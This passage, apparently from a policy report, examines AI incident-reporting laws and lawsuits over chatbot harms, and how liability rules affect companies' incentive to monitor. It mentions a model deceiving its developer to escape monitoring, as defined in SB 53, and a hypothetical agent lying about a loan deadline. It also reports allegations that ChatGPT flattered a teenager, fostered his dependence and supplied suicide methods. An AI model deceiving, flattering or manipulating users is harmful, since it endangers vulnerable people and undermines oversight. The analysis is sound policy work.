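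Two American laws sound as though they should cover these harms, because they require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. It counts four things as a critical safety incident:

- someone tampers with or steals a model's weights (its trained parameters), which leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true;
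- the developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

SB 53 can require a developer to report a model that deceives it, but almost never one that deceives only users. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident such as a cyberattack or the use of a biological weapon. If an update that made a model more flattering contributed to 60 separate suicides, the developer probably wouldn't have to report any of them, because they wouldn't count as a single incident.

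New York's RAISE Act follows the same approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* says that the governor signed the amended version in December 2025. The act gives large developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California.

A good reason to keep these laws narrow is that an office expecting a handful of reports about stolen models or biological weapons could miss one among thousands of complaints about chatbots. But under such narrow laws, a company that has reported no critical incidents hasn't shown that its product is safe for its users.

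Congress has passed no equivalent law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, none of which would override stronger state laws.

| Law | Who must watch | For what | Who is told | How soon | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26 (from December 2027) | Organizations that use high-risk systems | Risks and serious incidents | Provider, then authorities | Immediately for serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
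| AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 (in practice from December 2027) | Providers of high-risk systems | Performance and serious incidents | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringement | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| AI Act, Article 55, and Code of Practice | Developers of the most capable models | Systemic risks and serious incidents | AI Office | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
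| California SB 243 | Companion chatbot operators | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | User; state office from July 2027 | When the user expresses them; yearly to the state | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, through private lawsuits |
| California SB 1119 (from July 2027) | Operators that allow children | Imminent suicide or self-harm | Parent, or the child is connected to a crisis line | As soon as practicable for a parent | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation, plus damages |
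| New York companion law | AI companion operators | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm | User | On detection | $15,000 a day |
| China's interim measures | Emotional interaction services | Crisis, dependence and major financial loss | User; guardian or emergency contact in a crisis | Promptly | 200,000 yuan and an order to stop the service |
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
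| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | New York State | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |

### Whether a classifier can find "significant harm"

The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation depends on significant harm, which no detector measures directly. The Act's preamble refers to sufficiently important damage to physical health, psychological health or financial interests, but gives no figure. The Commission's guidelines add factors such as how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, and most of this information isn't in a transcript.

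Evidence of significant harm has to come largely from real use, because it would be indefensible to inflict real harm on participants in a laboratory experiment. Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measured milder outcomes for this reason.

Suppose the budgeting agent falsely tells 100,000 users that a loan offer ends tonight. A perfect classifier flags all 100,000 conversations, which establishes that the agent used a deceptive technique. Payment records show that 8% of these users (8,000) took the loan. After the company fixes the fault, it shows the same offer without the false deadline to 100,000 similar users, and 5% take it.

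The lie therefore led to about 3,000 extra loans. If a quarter of those borrowers later fall seriously behind on their payments, the lie will have contributed to significant harm in about 750 cases, or fewer than one in 130 flagged conversations. This estimate assumes the two groups are otherwise alike and the borrowers wouldn't have fallen behind without the loan.

| What the regulator has to show | Evidence | People |
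|---|---|---|
| A deceptive technique | Classifier, checked against the real deadline | 100,000 |
| A decision to take the loan | Payment records | 8,000 |
| A decision they would not otherwise have taken | Comparison with users who saw no false deadline | About 3,000 |
| Significant harm | Later missed payments | About 750 |

The classifier handles only the first row. The second row requires records of what people did, the third requires a comparison group, and the fourth requires data from months later. The lender may have that later data, but the agent's company may not.

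Psychological harm is even harder to detect. Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude conversations comes closest to doing so, but the signs of actual harm it counted, such as regretting a message, would rarely be significant in the legal sense. If a user lost her closest friendships, the transcript might not show it.

The woman who overpaid for her flight to Lisbon hasn't suffered significant harm by any ordinary standard, but many customers like her could together lose a great deal. The ban mentions harm to a "group of persons", and the guidelines treat scale as relevant, so a regulator could argue that such losses should be added together. No EU court has yet ruled on this question.

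A lower threshold would make the ban easier to enforce, because a regulator could rely on the manipulative attempt itself (the process harm). But it would also draw regulators into disputes over ordinary sales talk, which human raters already struggle to distinguish from manipulation. Accepting evidence about groups would be more practical. In the loan example, the comparison can't identify which of the 8,000 borrowers were among the 750, but it shows that the lie was reasonably likely to cause significant harm, which is all that Article 5 requires.

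## Lawsuits, liability and the incentive to monitor

Dozens of users and bereaved families have also sued AI companies, mostly in the United States. Their lawyers use monitoring records as evidence of what a company knew, which gives companies a reason to keep fewer records.

### How a claim is built

Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to stop taking his heart medicine, and he has a heart attack. To win a negligence claim, he has to prove that the company owed him a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, that this failure caused the heart attack, and that he suffered damage. The company might have failed by never testing the chatbot's medical advice.

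He could also bring a strict liability claim, which requires him to prove that the product was defective but not that the company was careless. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. A product can also be defective because the company didn't warn of a risk it knew about or one the scientific knowledge of the time would have revealed.

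Monitoring records can support several parts of such a case. If the company had seen similar conversations before, it could have foreseen the harm, which supports a duty to prevent it. If the company detected this man's danger and did nothing, a jury may find that it was careless. A California jury can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's losses, if it finds that the company consciously disregarded the danger.

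### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, contains seven claims. Four allege defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. The other three are for unfair business practices, wrongful death (the family's own losses) and a survival action (claims Adam could have brought himself).

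The alleged defects are features that encouraged Adam to depend on ChatGPT, such as its memory, human-like empathy and flattery. The lawyers allege that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother and gave him information about suicide methods. PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI over teen's ChatGPT-assisted death* quotes their argument that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a minor's trusted confidant and then do this.

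They also allege that OpenAI weakened its safeguards twice, in May 2024 by replacing an instruction to refuse conversations about self-harm with one to stay in the conversation, and in February 2025 by removing suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. In *News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint, the plaintiffs' side says these changes turn the case from one of reckless indifference to one of intentional misconduct.

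The complaint alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The flags allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Adam was 16.

Much of that rise may reflect heavier use, since the complaint also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. On those figures, the flags amounted to roughly 1% of his chats at both times, so tracking only the share of flagged messages would have shown little change. Counting flags per person would have shown that his had increased about eightfold.

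The lawyers also say that OpenAI claims in its documentation up to 99.8% accuracy in detecting self-harm content. Accuracy is a weak measure when such content is rare. If 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking, as OpenAI estimated in October 2025, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99.95% accurate.

It is harder to say whether a company "knows" something that only its software has recorded. The complaint doesn't establish that any employee saw the flags, and the New York Times investigation found that OpenAI's investigators did not at first search for self-harm. OpenAI could argue that a score nobody read isn't knowledge. The family could answer that a company that builds a system to identify users at risk is responsible for ignoring its results. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the Raines also allege that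 OpenAI could have stopped dangerous chats, as it does with requests for copyrighted material. If that is right, OpenAI could have used a simple safeguard even without human reviewers.

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but said his full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it.

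OpenAI could cite the 100 referrals as evidence that ChatGPT often responded as intended, while the plaintiffs could cite them as evidence that it repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't by themselves rule out liability, because California law requires a defendant's conduct to be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only one. But a jury might still conclude that he would have died even without ChatGPT.

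### The coordinated cases in San Francisco

California can put similar lawsuits before one judge while each family keeps its own claim. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) did this for twelve cases against OpenAI on 3 February, in a proceeding called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines, whose case was the oldest of the twelve, opposed it. The order paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over.

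Allan Brooks is one of the twelve plaintiffs. Unlike the Raines, he can show that he told OpenAI's support staff what had happened to him. But he wrote at the end of the three weeks, so his messages are better evidence of what OpenAI knew about the danger to later users than of what it could have done for him.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five of the first eight cases concern deaths and two concern minors. Four include claims of negligence per se, in which breaking a safety law can itself count as carelessness. Laws that require monitoring, such as California's SB 243, could make such claims more common.

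Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding, and in August he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a central dispute whose outcome could remove much of the case. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, and strict liability applies only to products. If the court agrees, the families will have to rely on claims such as negligence, and what OpenAI knew will matter much more.

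One of the newest cases concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say he had no history of mental health problems. If they can prove this, OpenAI can't repeat its argument from Raine about earlier risk factors. It could still argue that he used ChatGPT very little. His father speaks of "a few conversations" over three months, although one of the family's lawyers describes months of philosophical conversations.

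Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge let a separate case about two deaths continue alongside the proceeding, so state and federal courts may rule differently on the same product.

### Garcia and Kentucky against Character.ai

Another court has considered whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in Florida after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who had used Character.ai. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) explains that the judge treated the app as a product because Garcia's claims targeted its design features. Design features include the age checks and the characters' human-like manner, but not the ideas the characters express.

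The judge also refused, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment. The headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* (2025) makes this sound more final than it was. When deciding whether a case can proceed, a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling didn't establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict or appeal. The ruling doesn't bind the California court.

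Kentucky sued Character Technologies in the same month. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls it the first state action against an AI chatbot. The state alleges that the company misled parents about safety and designed the app to create emotional attachment. According to the complaint, one girl mentioned suicide at least 50 times, and the company neither notified her parents nor directed her to professional help. Kentucky wants a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits.

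Character Technologies' bankruptcy makes it harder to collect any money from the company. Under US law, a bankruptcy filing pauses most private lawsuits against a company. A state can usually continue an enforcement suit, but it has to seek payment through the bankruptcy case, like other creditors.

### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims about harmful products, particularly to parents. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. The states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain large identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit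 in June, so nine state courts may now consider many of the same claims.

The states allege that OpenAI created a false appearance of safety. They cite the age ratings it gave its app (12+ and 13+), safeguards that are easy to get around, and a promise of computing power for safety research that they say it didn't keep. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitated human emotion to manipulate users and make them dependent. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders to change ChatGPT, along with civil penalties and damages.

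These suits avoid some of the difficulties the families face. To show that OpenAI misled consumers, a state generally doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and it matters less whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The states still have to show that specific statements were misleading, and a vague promise to take safety seriously may not qualify.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", although "no system can be perfect". These protections only partly answer the states' complaint, because the states object to what OpenAI said about how well they work. OpenAI also said it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry rather than for one company. The article notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, and that 42 attorneys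 general joined the comparable litigation against Meta in 2023.

Monitoring data could be decisive in lawsuits over false claims. If a company advertises alerts to parents while its own tests show that most alerts fail, the tests could prove that it knew the advertisement was misleading. Publishing the failure rate would be a good defence, but saying nothing about how well the alerts work might be safer still. These lawsuits therefore encourage companies to make accurate claims, but not necessarily to disclose what their monitoring finds.

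### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it online. American courts are still debating whether software is a product. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. It is unclear when a chatbot that launched earlier, but changes every few weeks, becomes a new product.

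Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it first sold the product, but not if the defect came from an update under its control or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. A company that released an update like GPT-4o's in April 2025 could therefore be liable for resulting injuries even if the original model was safe. If a start-up built its companion app on another company's defective model, the injured person could sue both companies.

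The rules on evidence may affect monitoring even more. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence it has, while protecting trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely.

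These rules give companies less reason to hide records, but they don't reduce the incentive to avoid creating or keeping them. A company can't disclose a risk score it never calculated, or a chat it deleted under its normal schedule before anyone complained.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as the cost of the budgeting agent's loan or the extra £39 for the flight to Lisbon. It also wouldn't help a user whose emotional reliance was harmful but not a medically recognised condition. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product, so companies may also argue that a chatbot's reply is only information. Courts would then have to separate design from content, as Judge Conway did.

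### Why knowing can cost more

In a hypothetical example, a company's chatbot contributes to 100 serious injuries a year, and every injured person sues. Because the company doesn't monitor, only 20 of the people suing can prove that it knew of the danger. It pays them $2 million each, or $40 million in total.

If the company starts monitoring, it prevents 40 of the 100 serious injuries. But its records now help half of the other 60 people win, so it pays $60 million in damages. That is $20 million more than it would pay without monitoring, on top of the cost of monitoring itself. To break even on damages, it would have to prevent 60 of the injuries.

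Michigan Public (2026) reports that families from Tumbler Ridge are suing OpenAI for not reporting the shooter's account after its systems had flagged it. They also allege that ChatGPT was defective, but they could not have sued over a failure to report if the systems had not flagged the account.

The example exaggerates the advantage of ignorance, because real plaintiffs don't always have to prove that a company knew. Strict liability for a defective design doesn't depend on knowledge, and in negligence a company can be liable for dangers it should have discovered. After so many lawsuits and news reports, no large chatbot company can plausibly claim not to know that users may become suicidal or deluded. A company can more easily claim that it didn't know about a particular user or how often its latest model does harm.

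Records can also protect a company. OpenAI relies on Adam Raine's chat history for its claim that ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times. A company that could show it had detected a danger, warned the user and measured whether the warning worked would have a much better defence than one with no records. Companies have the strongest incentive to avoid monitoring when they don't expect to act on what they find.

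### Changing the incentive

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) proposes a federal duty of care that would require chatbot companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors, test for it and publish the results. The advocacy group argues that voluntary commitments aren't enough because companies can abandon them, and that such a law could have led OpenAI to find the missing hotline referrals in ChatGPT for Teens before launch. The second claim is plausible, since the Youth AI Safety Institute found the problem with a few thousand prompts.

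Negligence law already requires reasonable care, but a statute would make companies owe that duty whether a court called their chatbot a product or a service. A regulator could also enforce the duty before anyone was injured, if Congress gave it that power. However, the proposal protects only minors, and tests before launch would miss harm that develops over months. The philosophical argument that developers are fiduciaries would go further, because it includes a duty to look for such harm in adults too.

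Another remedy is to judge a company by what it should have known, whether or not it monitored its agents. A third is to protect the records of companies that monitor in good faith, so that plaintiffs can't use them in court. The table extends the invented example to compare these two rules.

| Rule | Company's choice | Serious injuries | Successful claims | Damages paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liable only if it knew | No monitoring | 100 | 20 | $40 million |
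| Liable only if it knew | Monitoring | 60 | 30 | $60 million |
| Liable if it should have known | No monitoring | 100 | 50 | $100 million |
| Liable if it should have known | Monitoring | 60 | 30 | $60 million |
| Records protected | No monitoring | 100 | 20 | $40 million |
| Records protected | Monitoring | 60 | 12 | $24 million |

Monitoring is cheaper for the company under both rules. The should-have-known standard is better for victims, because 30 of the 60 injured people win instead of 12. It also gives the company a stronger reason to monitor, because monitoring saves it $40 million in damages rather than $16 million.

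It is hard to decide what a company should have known. After a teenager's death, a few hundred flags on the account may look like an obvious warning to a jury that sees only that teenager's messages. At the time, they were among millions of flags, far more than reviewers could read. Holding companies liable for what they should have known could also push them to collect more intimate data and alert more families by mistake, because missed cases lead to lawsuits more often than false alarms do.

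Under a better standard, liability would depend on whether the company had a reasonable monitoring programme. The company would have to measure common harms regularly, know its detectors' error rates and respond to clear warnings within a set time. The developer of a small app could meet the standard by joining a shared study. OpenAI's request for industry-wide rules is reasonable here, because strict duties for one company could lead teenagers to switch to less careful competitors.

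Protection for records has a precedent. In most US courts, plaintiffs can't use a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the product was defective, although California allows this in strict liability cases. The rule is meant to avoid discouraging repairs, but it doesn't cover the internal report that prompted the repair.

Complete protection for a company's monitoring records would go too far, because it would let the company study a danger, do nothing and keep the study out of court. It could also deprive families like the Raines of evidence about their own children. A narrower rule could protect studies covering all users if the company sent the results to a regulator and acted on them promptly, but still allow each user's own records to be used in court. It would then be less risky for the company to measure a problem than to ignore it.

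Companies can also object on free speech grounds to any duty that covers what a chatbot says. This objection is weakest against rules about design, such as how a product responds to repeated signs of suicidal intent, and strongest against rules that prohibit expressing particular ideas. The two kinds of rules are hard to separate in the Habib case, where the family objects to philosophical conversations about suffering.

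### What courts cannot do

Lawsuits are slow. Almost 20 months after Adam Raine's death, lawyers in the coordinated cases were still arguing about whether ChatGPT is a product, and OpenAI had changed its models many times. Courts can move quickly when someone asks them to stop an immediate danger. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that in April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked and hand over his chat logs. The alleged victim's lawyer said this took less than one business day. The alleged victim knew she was in danger, but people whom a chatbot is deceiving usually don't know that they are.

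Someone also has to discover the harm and connect it to the chatbot. The Raines' lawyers say that OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if the family hadn't searched Adam's devices. The woman who stopped answering her sister's calls might never suspect her companion app. Even if she did, few lawyers would take her case, because she would have no diagnosis, no financial loss and no single reply to show a judge.

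Courts struggle most when a company has clearly harmed a group but nobody can tell which members. In the earlier example, 8,000 people took the budgeting agent's loan after it lied about the deadline, and about 3,000 of them would otherwise have refused, so there is about a 37.5% chance that the lie changed any one borrower's decision. In a civil case, each borrower usually has to show that the lie more likely than not made the difference. If they had only these statistics, all 8,000 could lose, including the 3,000 or so who took the loan because of the lie. A state that sued over the false deadline could avoid this problem, because it wouldn't have to identify the borrowers the lie had persuaded.
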